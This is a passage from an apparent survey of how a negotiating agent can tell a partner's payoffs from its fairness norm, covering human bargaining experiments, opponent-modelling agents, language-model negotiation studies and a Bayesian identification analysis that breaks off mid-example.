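In the third game, the player with the larger prize got about a third of the tickets on average. But Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, reports that when prizes were known and unequal, agreements clustered around two points. One was an equal split of the tickets. The other gave both players the same expected money, which here meant 75% of the tickets for the player with the smaller prize and 25% for the other. An agent that learned about people from the average might expect its partner to have a two-to-one weighted norm, although few pairs behaved that way.

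### What do people equalise?

The 1979 results didn't explain why players who didn't know each other's prizes split the tickets equally. They might have followed a scale-invariant rule such as the Nash solution, or equalised the tickets because both could see them. To find out, Roth and Malouf ran a new experiment in which 46 pairs of players divided chips through computer terminals.

In two of the games, player 1 could get at most 150 chips and player 2 at most 75, and player 1 had to give up two chips for each one player 2 gained. With utility linear in money, the Nash solution would give them 75 and 37.5 chips. When each player knew only the value of their own chips, they again came close to equal numbers of chips, about 50 each. So even when players couldn't compare money, the outcomes weren't scale invariant, because the players compared chips.

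When both players knew that a chip was worth 1 cent to player 1 and 3 cents to player 2, player 1 got more chips. Of the 41 efficient agreements in this condition, 37 split the chips equally, split the money equally, or fell somewhere in between. On average, player 1's lead in chips was about three quarters of what an equal split of the money would have required.

An agent can't assume that its partner compares gains in utility, or even in money. A partner that settles for 30 of 90 units might be equalising profits, and a partner with the same payoffs might insist on 45 because it can't see the agent's profits. The second partner would have the same idea of fairness but less information.

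In another experiment, which Roth describes, the lottery prizes were chips. Each player knew how many chips the other could win but not what they were worth. This information had little effect, and players still split the tickets equally. If knowing the other side's prize mattered only because it gave players more arguments to use, the number of chips should have affected the split as much as a sum of money did. Money seems to have had a social meaning for players that chips did not.

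When there is more than one plausible measure of fairness, bargainers may choose different ones. *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant* studies bargaining in which only one party bears risk after the deal. This unequal risk made agreement harder, and the study presents evidence that it did so by creating competing fairness norms.

Roth and Malouf also have evidence on what people do with units that only one side can use. In one lottery game, player 1 could get at most 60% of the tickets and player 2 at most 30%, and neither limit depended on what the other received. Strict equality would have meant 30/30 and wasted half of player 1's possible tickets. The players agreed on 60/30 in 17 of 19 trials and on 30/30 in only one.

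Most of these players didn't throw tickets away to achieve equality, so a tight cap on the partner's share is a poor way to tell an egalitarian norm from a weighted one in people.

### Who has to know the prizes?

If people sincerely wanted equal expected money, a player with a large prize would accept fewer tickets even when the other player didn't know its size. Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, set out to separate the effects of what each bargainer knows. One player's prize was $20 and the other's was $5. Only the $20 player, only the $5 player, both or neither knew the opponent's prize, and in half of the eight conditions the players also knew who had been told what.

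If the $20 player gets 20% of the tickets and the $5 player gets 80%, each expects $4. Roth reports that a second cluster of agreements formed around this split only when the $5 player knew both prizes. When only the $20 player knew both, or neither player did, the agreements clustered around 50/50.

So the players who stood to lose from the money standard mostly didn't apply it unless the other side was in a position to ask for it. They may have sincerely thought an equal chance of winning was fair, and conceded when they met someone who disagreed. Either way, an agent may see its partner follow a norm only when somebody holds the partner to it. If the agent doesn't know what a unit is worth to its partner, a 45/45 deal is weak evidence of whether the partner would accept 30 once the agent found out.

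Asking for more was also costly. The slides give the rates at which bargaining failed:

| Who knew both prizes | Failure rate when players knew who had been told what | Failure rate when they didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

The worst case was a $5 player who knew both prizes facing a $20 player who knew only their own, when neither could be sure what the other had been told. The $5 player could not tell whether the $20 player's doubt was honest or a bargaining ploy. In the conditions without common knowledge, the extra failures to reach a deal offset the better terms, and the $5 players earned no more on average than they would have without knowing the other prize. An agent that recorded only successful deals would overestimate how well the money standard served these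 players.

Information has a similar effect in other kinds of bargaining. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, both get nothing. *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed* finds that offers are lower and are accepted more often when the size of the sum is not common knowledge, as most earlier studies also found.

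### Habits that look like norms

Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, suspected that prizes matter because they change what people expect the other side to accept. They tested this by giving people different expectations about the same game.

According to the slides, one player had a $40 prize and the other a $10 prize, both knew this, and everyone played 25 games. In the first 15, a control group played against people, while the other players thought they were facing people but were actually facing a computer program. In one group, the program led the $40 players to expect about 20% of the tickets and the $10 players about 80%. In another, it led both to expect half. In the last ten games, the members of each group bargained with one another and could see how their opponents had done in games 11 to 15.

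Roth and Schoumaker found that different expectations could be self-sustaining, and that players with different expectations earned different amounts even though the prizes, the rules and the range of possible deals were the same for all.

This adds the possibility that the partner settles for 30 because its previous counterparts never gave it more, which doesn't fit neatly under payoffs or norms. The partner might think the split is unfair but see no point in asking for 45. An agent could check for this by seeing whether the partner's demands drift after a few better offers, since demands based on a firmly held norm would stay the same.

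### Do people respond to their outside options?

Several of the tests for separating a partner's utilities from its fairness norm involve changing the partner's disagreement payoff. These tests rely on the assumption that an outside option raises the partner's share in the way a bargaining solution predicts.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, compared two predictions about how an outside option affects bargaining. The conventional approach treats the outside option as a disagreement payoff in the Nash solution. A model of the bargaining process itself predicts that the option makes no difference unless the party would actually leave to take it, which is known as the outside option principle. Their experiment favoured the second prediction.

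The two can be far apart. Suppose both sides value each unit at 1, the agent has no outside option and the pie is 90:

| Partner's outside option | Share if it sets the disagreement payoff | Share if it matters only when better than an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 45 |
| 20 | 55 | 45 |
| 40 | 65 | 45 |
| 60 | 75 | 60 |

An agent that expected the first pattern and saw the second would think the partner's norm became more generous as the partner's outside option improved from 0 to 40. The agent would do better to raise that option until the partner would rather leave than accept its usual share, or to have talks break down at random, which makes the disagreement payoff matter even if no one walks out.

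Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, drew new disagreement payoffs at random for each game and told both players what they were. People responded about half as much as theory predicts, both to their own disagreement payoff and to their opponent's. They under-responded both in free bargaining and in a game where players made simultaneous demands, and continued to do so in later rounds and after moderate changes in the stakes. A simple model in which people care about each other's payoffs could explain this, but risk aversion couldn't.

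Half the predicted response is enough to ruin an inference. Suppose a partner with ordinary utility and equal weights responds half as much as the Nash solution requires, and the agent interprets its share of 90 as if it responded fully. The agent could use the share to work out either the disagreement payoff or the weight w that the norm puts on the agent's gains:

| True disagreement payoff | Share under full response | Share under half response | Disagreement payoff inferred with equal weights | Weight w inferred if the payoff is known |
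|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | 30 | 37.5 | −15 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 45 | 45 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 60 | 52.5 | 15 | 0.63 |

The partner never changes, but it seems to favour itself when it fears a loss and to favour the agent when it has a good alternative. More data of this kind would make the agent more confident in the wrong answer.

Weak responses to outside options also make the test for diminishing returns less reliable. For a partner that takes a third of every pie, an outside option of 30 should raise its share of 90 to 50 if its utility is linear, and to 57.7 if it has a Nash norm and utility √y. If both responses were half as large, the shares would be 40 and about 44. Neither share would match either prediction, and the gap between them would fall from 7.7 units to less than 4. The agent would first have to estimate how strongly people respond in general, using partners whose utilities it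 knows.

In *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, Kahn and Murnighan (1993) varied outside options, patience, the risk of a breakdown and who moved first. The data largely refuted the theory's predictions, and players without an outside option demanded more than predicted. But behavior tended to differ more between two situations when the theory predicted a larger difference. The direction of a change in the partner's demands may therefore be more reliable than its size.

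### Which axioms survive free bargaining?

Navarro and Veszteg, whose test of the axioms was mentioned earlier, gave 210 people in Paris and Tokyo a more realistic task. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, with free chat and as many proposals as they liked. The hens laid eggs, which the experimenters bought for real money. The farms differed in how many eggs each hen laid, how heavily large harvests were taxed and how many hens the owner would get without a deal. Both players could see these differences, and a simulator showed what each would earn from any division.

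Across 12 such situations, the most common agreement gave both sides equal money. The data supported efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity, as well as independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions predicted the agreements poorly.

In five of the situations, equal payoffs left one player with less money than no deal would have, and a significant fraction of pairs agreed on them anyway. They did so when it cost that player up to 44% of their disagreement payoff, but rarely when it cost 62% or more. The experiment had no situations in between, so it doesn't show where in that range agreement becomes rare.

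This undermines the assumption, made in many of the identification results, that nobody accepts less than their disagreement payoff. If a partner with an offer of 60 elsewhere accepts 45 for the sake of equality, an agent that takes the deal as proof that the partner's alternative was worth no more than 45 will be wrong.

The rule that economists call "deal me out" came closest to the agreements on average. It picks the split nearest to equal money that leaves neither side worse off than no deal. The last column of the outside-option table shows the same pattern. The egalitarian solution came second. But the average again combines different kinds of behavior. Some pairs chose equal money even when it left one side worse off than no deal, while most of the others gave each side at least its disagreement payoff.

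A 2025 experiment further supports the egalitarian solution. Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello first estimated bargaining power at 1/2, then limited buyers' money. They found strong evidence against the Nash solution and for Kalai's proportional solution, which is the same as the egalitarian solution when bargaining power is equal.

### Estimating fairness ideals directly

All these experiments infer a norm from what two people agree on. In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, Cappelen, Hole, Sørensen and Tungodden (2007) removed the bargaining. Participants first produced money, and the amount depended on how much they chose to invest and on a rate of return they didn't choose. One member of each pair then divided the pair's total, and the other had no say.

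The model has two unknowns for each person, a fairness ideal and the weight the person gives it relative to their own income. The three possible ideals are equal shares, shares in proportion to investment, and letting people keep what they produced. Under the second, people are responsible for their choices but not for their luck.

A single division can't show both which fairness ideal a person holds and how much weight they give it. Suppose someone who produced 400 is paired with someone who produced 200 and takes 450 of the 600. They may believe in equal shares and have taken 150 more than they think is fair, or believe in keeping what one produces and have taken only 50 more. If the same person is then paired with someone who also produced 400, both ideals call for 400 each. Assuming people exceed their fair share by an amount proportional to the total, the first explanation predicts that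 they take 600 of the 800, and the second predicts about 467.

Cappelen and colleagues compared choices across situations like these to estimate how common each ideal was and how the weights varied. They found substantial support for more than one ideal within the same group. The method works because the researchers know what each person produced and treat money as the payoff. It estimates the mix of ideals in a population more reliably than any one person's ideal, because each person makes only a few choices.

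Other researchers have removed self-interest instead of estimating it. They ask a spectator, who earns the same however they divide it, to split money between two strangers. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020) used this design in *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism* and found that Americans and Norwegians differed significantly in what they thought was fair, but not in how much they valued efficiency.

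An agent could borrow the idea by asking its partner to divide something between two other parties whose payoffs are known. The partner's utility and outside option would then not affect the division. But people's judgements as spectators may not hold in negotiations where they have something to gain.

### Is laboratory money utility?

One objection to most of these results is that experimenters control money, not utility. Random assignment partly answers it. In Nydegger and Owen's third condition, all ten players with the more valuable chips might have been unusually risk-averse by chance, but that is hard to believe. Unusual risk aversion remains a plausible explanation for a single partner that nobody assigned to its position.

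Researchers can also measure utility. Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker (1988), in *Risk Aversion in Bargaining*, sorted people by risk aversion, based on their choices between gambles, and paired more cautious players with less cautious ones. They added a third possible payoff for each player so that attitudes to risk could matter again. Theory predicts that caution hurts a bargainer unless a deal might turn out worse than no deal, in which case it should help. The results supported this, which suggests that people's choices between gambles reveal something about how they bargain. But at the experiment's stakes, risk aversion may have mattered less than the pull of equal tickets and equal money.

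Lottery tickets fix a player's utility only if the player cares about nothing but their own prize. A player who also wants the other side to do well, or hates to see it do better, has more than two outcomes to compare. People with a sense of fairness may well have such preferences, so the design is least reliable for the people whose norms are most interesting.

The same behavior can count as evidence about payoffs or about a norm, depending on the model. Anbarci and Feltovich explain the weak response to disagreement payoffs by bargainers' preferences over each other's earnings. Navarro and Veszteg explain a similar pattern by the bargaining solution, but suggest that different utility functions might organise their data differently.

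In Nydegger and Owen's chip experiment, a Nash norm with a little envy predicts the same split as an egalitarian norm without any. Suppose both players have a Nash norm, but each cent by which a player is behind lowers that player's utility as much as losing half a cent. If the player with the 2-cent chips gets 20 chips and the other gets 40, both earn 40 cents, and the product of their utilities is 40 × 40 = 1,600. If one chip moves to the player with the 2-cent chips, they earn 42 and 39 cents. The second player's utility falls to 37.5, and the product falls to 1,575. Moving a chip the other way lowers the product to about 1,497. The Nash norm with envy therefore predicts 40 cents each, and it also predicts the even splits in the other two conditions.

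It could help to separate them if the second player chose privately between 39 cents with 42 for the other player, and 38 cents for both. The envious player prefers 38 each, since getting 39 while the other gets 42 is worth only 37.5 to them. A player who cares only about their own cents, and uses the egalitarian norm only to judge deals, takes the 39.

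## How do existing negotiating agents deal with the two unknowns?

Experimenters can set people's payoffs and offer them private choices, but an agent in a real negotiation usually can't. Most existing methods treat either the partner's payoffs or the partner's way of bargaining as known, and then learn the other.

### Known payoffs and a list of norms

Stastny and colleagues gave their agents the other player's payoffs, but not the welfare function that player follows. A welfare function scores an outcome using both players' payoffs, so it can serve as a fairness norm.

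The basic algorithm is a form of tit-for-tat. Before play, the agent learns a cooperative policy that maximises one welfare function and a punishment policy that minimises the other player's reward. During play, it compares the rewards from the other player's actual move with those from the move the cooperative policy would have made. If the difference suggests defection, the agent switches to the punishment policy for a while.

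The norm-adaptive version has a list of welfare functions. If the other player seems to be following a different function, the agent picks again from its list. It checks for this first and punishes only what still looks like defection.

The researchers tried this in their coin game with a utilitarian welfare function and an inequality-averse one, which subtracts a penalty for unequal rewards from the sum of the payoffs. In the table, 0 means the players kept each other from getting any coins, and 1 means they achieved the highest possible value of one of the two functions.

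| Norms of the player in seat A | Seat B: utilitarian only | Seat B: inequality-averse only | Seat B: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

A rigid utilitarian in seat A and a rigid inequality-averse agent in seat B scored only 0.12. The score rose to 0.91 when the utilitarian could adapt and to 0.69 when the inequality-averse agent could. With the seats swapped, the two rigid agents scored 0.92, so adapting could add little.

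A partner can exploit an agent that accepts either function by accepting only the inequality-averse one, which the agent will then follow. Stastny and colleagues also derive a limit on how well agents can do without becoming exploitable. Suppose the agent's norm calls for 60/30 and the partner's for 45/45, and neither side could gain by deviating alone from either split. If each plays for its own norm, the agent gets at most 45, because its best response to a partner playing for 45/45 is to accept that split. For the same reason, the partner gets at most 30. A policy that does better than this against a range of norms can't be in equilibrium, so some partner can exploit it.

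Someone also has to write the list of norms the agent considers. Stastny and colleagues focus on impartial welfare functions, whose value stays the same when the players swap payoffs. This excludes some unreasonable demands. If the possible payoffs are (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial function prefers the second, because swapping the players in the first gives (10, 15), which is better for both. But it also excludes a norm that gives the agent's gains twice the weight of the partner's. An agent with only impartial norms on its list would never consider that such a norm might explain a share of 30.

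These agents use the other player's payoffs at every stage: to compute welfare, to train the cooperative policy, and to tell a different norm from defection. Suppose such an agent believes that each unit is worth 1 to its partner, when it is really worth 2 and the partner has an egalitarian norm. The partner proposes 60/30. Under the payoffs the agent believes in, the Nash, egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions all require 45/45, and only the utilitarian solution allows 60/30. The agent would conclude that its partner was a utilitarian who didn't mind how the units were divided, and might then ask for all 90.

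### Learning the norm from decisions

The method of Pardeshi and colleagues searches a continuous family of norms, so it doesn't need a short list. In one of their examples, a non-profit distributes food to hundreds of organisations, presumably with some idea of fairness in mind. The observer knows everyone's utilities, which must be positive and lie within fixed bounds. The algorithm then looks for the best-fitting power p, which plays the same role as γ in the family that Chiappori and colleagues describe, where 1 is utilitarian and 0 is Nash.

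If the decision maker gives every option a numerical score instead of comparing pairs, and the observer knows everyone's weight, the number of examples needed doesn't depend on how many people are affected. For comparisons involving two people with unknown weights, the formula requires about 10 million examples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error rate within 10 percentage points of the best in the family. This is a worst-case bound, and learning would normally be much faster.

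The guarantees don't cover errors in the recorded utilities. If everyone's true utility is the square root of the recorded number, a utilitarian maximises the sum of the square roots. The algorithm would then report p = 1/2, halfway between the utilitarian and Nash norms.

Researchers have made the same kind of assumption when fitting fairness preferences to language models. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the amounts in ultimatum games as utilities. Gemma, a Google model, played the responder, and the paper uses the lowest offer that Gemma accepted more than half the time to estimate how much the model disliked getting less than the proposer.

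In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, getting x when the other side gets more is worth x minus α times the difference, and rejecting is worth 0. A responder that would accept 30 out of 90 but nothing less has an α of 1, since 30 − 1 × (60 − 30) = 0. But a responder that doesn't care about inequality and has an outside option of 30 would have the same threshold.

### Known strategy, unknown preferences

Long before language models, programs bargained over deals with several parts, such as price and delivery date, and they often modeled their opponents. *An Autonomous Negotiating Agent Framework with Reinforcement Learning Based Strategies* (2021) lists four things that such opponent models commonly estimate, none of which is a fairness norm: which offers the opponent will accept, its deadline, its utility function and its bidding strategy.

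An offer reveals something about the opponent's utility only if the agent has some idea of how the opponent chooses its offers. Koen Hindriks and Dmytro Tykhonov developed an influential Bayesian approach in 2008, and Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, build on it. The part that uses offers works like this:

1. The agent lists many hypotheses about the opponent's utility. Each one gives a weight to every issue and a value to every option.
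2. It assumes a target utility for each round, which starts high and falls as the opponent concedes.
3. When an offer arrives, it calculates the offer's utility U under each hypothesis and compares it with the target u′. The likelihood of the offer is proportional to exp(−(U − u′)²/(2σ²)), where σ sets how far offers can stray from the target.
4. It multiplies each hypothesis's previous probability by this likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

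*MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (2019) describes Bayesian learning of this kind as assuming only that the opponent concedes at a roughly constant rate, a weaker assumption than other methods make. But many negotiators don't concede at a constant rate. In *Studying the impact of negotiation environments on negotiation teams' performance* (2016), some simulated opponents use a "Boulware" tactic, conceding very little until the deadline is near.

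A wrong assumption about concessions can lead to a wrong conclusion about the norm. For example, a partner might make five demands for a share of the 90 units and then settle for 30.

| Round | Units the partner demands | Utility as a fraction of the maximum, if utility is √y | Utility as a fraction of the maximum, if utility is y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 72.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
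| 3 | 57.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 44.1 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 32.4 | 0.6 | 0.36 |

An agent that assumes steady concessions would infer a utility of √y, because the partner then gives up the same amount of utility each round. With that utility, a Nash norm explains the final share of 30. But the partner may value every unit equally and make its largest concessions first, in which case a weighted norm explains the 30. Both explanations fit every demand exactly. The Boulware tactic, which is to hold out until the end, causes the opposite error. A partner that uses it and values every unit equally would seem to value each extra unit more than the one before.

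*The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020) points out that the partner's strategy may also change during the talks. More recent agents still treat preferences and strategy as separate problems. For example, the agent in *ChargingBoul* (2025) estimates its opponent's preferences from how often each option appears in the opponent's bids, and uses another model for the bidding strategy.

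Konishi and colleagues add evidence from what the parties say. A language model turns statements such as "this issue is important to us" into probabilities, which the agent combines with probabilities inferred from the offers. The researchers tested this method with GPT-4.1 in a six-party negotiation over a sports facility, where only 3 of 720 possible deals were acceptable to everyone. All six parties agreed in 37% of trials when they had no explicit model of one another, in 56% when every party modelled the others from offers alone, and in 62% when they also used language. The method assumes that the parties are broadly truthful. It doesn't infer their disagreement payoffs, a task the researchers list as future work.

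Some agents don't try to learn what their partner considers acceptable. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) describes one that sets its minimum offer by type of opponent: 37% of the pie for humans, 26% for other agents, and 32% when it doesn't know which it faces. In price negotiations, the agent infers the opponent's limit from a known set of possible values, and it doesn't assume that an opponent who stops changing their demand has reached that limit.

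### What do language models' splits resemble?

A language model can negotiate without a programmed utility function or fairness norm. Researchers can still assign it payoffs and compare its deals with the standard bargaining solutions.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargain with copies of themselves over cheap goods such as rice and soap. Each side had a reservation price, the most the buyer would pay or the least the seller would take. When both sides knew both prices, the buyer got between 50% and 56% of the surplus on average. This is equally close to the Nash, egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, which coincide here because the problem was symmetric, like the plain pie.

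The split changed when only one side knew both prices. The uninformed side got 58% to 70% of the surplus, although theory predicts that the informed side will do better. Buyers running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 70% when only the seller knew both prices, and 32% when only the buyer did. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed side did better because it opened with tougher demands, based on the range of prices it thought possible, and because the informed side conceded more. Only the two sides' information differed between these cases, but an observer who took the splits as evidence of a norm would think that Claude had gone from favouring itself to favouring others.

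Instructions can have a similar effect. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the patience requested in the prompt had the most influence on how the two sides divided the surplus, accounting for 90% of the explained variance. This patience is separate from what a delay costs the firm that uses the agent. A partner that settles for 30 may therefore be following a prompt to be impatient, which reveals neither its owner's payoffs nor anyone's idea of fairness.

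Bargaining skill also affects the split, so some partners that take a third of the pie may just be bad at bargaining. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran 15,000 negotiations between five frontier models with private reservation prices. Models that opened aggressively, conceded in measured steps and were patient got the best results. Models that conceded quickly got the smallest share of the surplus as buyers and closed the fewest deals.

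### Do language models respond to their outside options?

Tests that change a partner's outside option work only if the partner responds to the change. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that four small OpenAI models mostly didn't. The models negotiated the price of a house, with a seller who would accept no less than $225,000 and a buyer who would pay no more than $235,000. People given the same task typically settled at the midpoint, but the models tended towards the extremes. When the prompt included details about the house, GPT-4.1-nano's median price was $235,000 whether the seller had a strong alternative and little time pressure or a weak alternative and a lot of time pressure.

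Those models are now old, but newer evidence is also mixed. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports a test in which twelve models accepted or rejected a fixed series of offers. Only one model had the acceptance threshold that its outside option implied. Two moved their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough, and two moved them the wrong way. Three had no threshold, and one of those accepted 10 points instead of a guaranteed 40 in all 540 games.

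Another model had a threshold only after the payoffs changed, and that threshold matched the typical human value instead of the one implied by the model's outside option. An agent could easily mistake such a threshold for a fairness norm. The study treats it as a memorised boundary, and warns that a model's average behaviour can't show whether the model has a preference or is failing to respond to the situation.

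Some models follow their disagreement payoffs closely in simple settings. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), three copies of a Qwen3 model represented different groups and voted on plans. A single no vote gave every group its disagreement payoff. The representatives approved all 37 plans that benefited everyone. In all 83 cases where a plan would have made one group lose points, that group's representative voted no. Each representative had been told to get the best payoff for its own group, so a payoff-maximiser would have voted the same way, and the votes don't reveal a norm.

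An agent should therefore check that a language model responds to outside options before using one to test it. It could offer the model a choice between a small sum and a larger guaranteed one.

### Can language models infer a partner's payoffs?

The agent may be a language model. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, tested whether such agents learn what their partners want. Two families of models negotiated over five issues in 160 pairs, and the researchers then asked each model about its partner's hidden payoffs. The models identified the partner's top priority 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Their estimates of the partner's disagreement payoff were off by an average of 22.9 points on a 100-point scale. The same proportional error on a pie of 90 would be about 20 units, enough to shift the Nash split by 10.

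To find out where the errors came from, Li and colleagues gave transcripts of finished negotiations to a model that hadn't taken part, and varied only the payoffs they assigned to it. The model correctly named the partner's top priority 67% of the time when its own priorities matched the partner's, but only 52% of the time when they were reversed. The evidence about the partner was identical, so the model was partly attributing its own priorities to the partner.

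An agent that projected its own value of 1 per unit onto the double-value partner would mistake that partner's payoffs for an unusual norm.

Better information about a partner's preferences doesn't necessarily lead to better bargaining. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, gave models a ranked list of the other side's priorities in a negotiation over a car. The models described those priorities accurately in their reasoning. But when only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither side had one. The final price depended much more on the first price proposed than on the two sides' utilities. An agent that inferred its partner's utilities from the final price would mostly be measuring the effect of the opening offer.

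### Has anyone inferred both?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested an agent that infers a partner's utilities and fairness norm together, by weighing combinations of the two. Two recent projects come close. In one of them, *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiating model has to estimate the other side's reservation price and the probabilities that the other side is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. These estimates cover both a payoff and a bargaining style, but they don't identify a fairness norm, because an aggressive seller can have any idea of fairness or none.

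*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) jointly estimates a language model's preferences and the imperfect way it turns them into choices. One of the preferences is a weight on inequality, positive if the model dislikes unequal payoffs and negative if it seeks them. That weight is much closer to a fairness norm than a bargaining stance is. However, the method measures inequality as the gap between the payoffs in the game, so it assumes that a point is worth the same to both sides.

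## How should an agent reason when both are unknown?

An agent that knows neither its partner's payoffs nor its norm can treat each combination of the two as a separate hypothesis and use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each. Abels and colleagues use much the same method outside bargaining, to estimate a language model's preferences and its decision errors together. Bargaining is difficult because some combinations predict the same deals, so the agent has to choose its observations carefully and may still have to act without knowing which combination is correct.

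### The calculation

1. Prior: the agent lists the combinations of utility function, disagreement payoff and norm that it considers possible, and gives each a probability. Five norms, ten utility functions and ten disagreement payoffs make 500 combinations.
2. Likelihood: for each combination, the agent solves the bargaining problem to get a predicted share m. Real partners don't hit the prediction exactly. If their deviations follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the likelihood of an observed share x is proportional to exp(−(x − m)²/(2σ²)).
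3. Posterior: the agent updates and rescales the probabilities, as Bayesian opponent models do. To find the probability of a norm, it adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that contain that norm.
4. Decision: for each offer it could make, the agent works out how likely the partner is to accept under each combination, and chooses the offer with the best average payoff.

The likelihood of a refusal is the probability that the least the partner would accept is more than the offer. To compute the likelihood of an opening demand, the agent also needs a model of how the partner makes concessions.

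The agent should infer the partner's utility function and norm together rather than settle on the utility function first, because different combinations of the two can explain the same behavior. Abels and colleagues give the example of a player who puts little into a shared pot, who may care little about others, plan only one step ahead or discount the future. If the researchers assumed in advance how the player plans, any mistake in that assumption could lead them to misjudge the player's preferences.

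The agent has to simplify the problem somehow. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents learn social rules by watching one another. Each assumes that the others already know and follow the rules, so it doesn't have to infer what they believe about the rules. Even with this assumption, an exact calculation would have to go through every possible subset of the rules.

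### Two tests of four explanations

The four explanations of why a partner settles for a third of every pie each start with a prior probability of 25%, and σ is 2 units. The table shows how the probabilities change.

| What the agent has seen | Egalitarian, utility 2y | Nash, utility √y | Kalai–Smorodinsky, utility y^0.369 | Weighted Nash, utility y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
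| Any number of ordinary splits | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| The partner takes 57 of 90 with an outside option of 30 | 0.1% | 49% | 51% | 0.1% |
| The partner then takes 29 of 90 when it has room for only 45 | 0.2% | 99.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

No number of ordinary splits changes the probabilities of the four explanations. If all four predict that the partner will take 30 of 90 units and the partner takes 31, each is wrong by 1 unit. All four probabilities therefore shrink by the same factor, and rescaling returns them to their previous values.

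With the outside option, the egalitarian and weighted Nash explanations predict a share of 50, which is 7 units too low, so their likelihood is exp(−49/8), or about 0.002. The Nash explanation predicts 57.7, with a likelihood of 0.93, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky explanation predicts 57.5, with a likelihood of 0.97. The cap then separates those two, because the Nash explanation predicts 30 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky explanation predicts 21.5. The cap alone wouldn't have been enough, since it would have left the other three explanations at about a third each.

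The same thing happens in other statistical models that the data can't fully identify. According to *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016), the data eventually determine the region containing the truth, and the prior determines how probability is spread within it.

Data can still be informative about a quantity they don't identify if the prior links it to one they do, as Florens and Simoni (2021) show in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*. For example, ordinary splits show how much the partner's share varies between deals. If the agent believed that egalitarian partners were more consistent than Nash partners, shares of 30, 30 and 30 would favour the egalitarian explanation. But the agent would be relying on its belief about consistency, which ordinary splits can't test.

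### When the data barely help

Enough outside-option tests would separate the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky explanations, because their predictions differ by 0.28 units, but with noise of 2 units this would take a very long time. If two predictions are d units apart and the noise has standard deviation σ, each trial adds an average of d²/(2σ²) to the log-likelihood ratio in favour of the true explanation. The next table shows how many trials the agent would need for the expected total to reach ln 20, which corresponds to odds of 20 to 1 if the two explanations started out equally likely.

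| Test on a pie of 90 | Difference between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky predictions | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split | 0 | no number is enough |
| Partner has an outside option of 10 | 0.28 | about 310 |
| Partner has an outside option of 30 | 0.28 | about 300 |
| Partner has an outside option of 60 | 0.08 | about 3,700 |
| Partner can take at most 45 | 8.5 | 1 |

The outside option distinguishes the two explanations in principle, but the identification is weak. Few partners will sit through 300 negotiations, and even after 300 there is about a one in nine chance that the evidence will favour the wrong explanation. By contrast, one trial with the cap typically gives odds of more than 8,000 to 1.

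A small error in the model can also matter more than the noise. If a Nash partner consistently asked for 0.3 units less than the formula predicts, it would look like a Kalai–Smorodinsky partner, and more trials would only make the agent more confident in the mistake.

Before collecting any data, the agent can simulate each test under every pair of explanations and choose one whose predictions differ by much more than the noise. For continuous quantities, such as a weight and a disagreement payoff, *Partial Identification of Parametric Statistical Models* (2007) describes the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the data respond to small changes in each quantity. If one of the matrix's eigenvalues is zero, the quantities can change together in some way without affecting the predictions, at least for small changes. This happens with a single pie of 90, where raising the weight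 w and the disagreement payoff together can keep the partner's share at 30. An eigenvalue close to zero is a sign of weak identification.

### When a wrong prior is never corrected

Unresolved ambiguity does no harm while the agent faces the same kind of deal, since all the explanations predict the partner's behavior equally well, but it becomes a problem when the situation changes. *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (Clifton, 2021) gives an example based on the ultimatum game.

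The pot is worth 1, and the responder considers any offer below 0.4 unfair. It has two possible reasons to refuse. F is how much it dislikes accepting an unfair offer, and I is how much it expects to gain later from a reputation for refusing such offers. The responder gets s − F if it accepts an unfair offer s and expects I if it refuses, so it accepts only when s > F + I.

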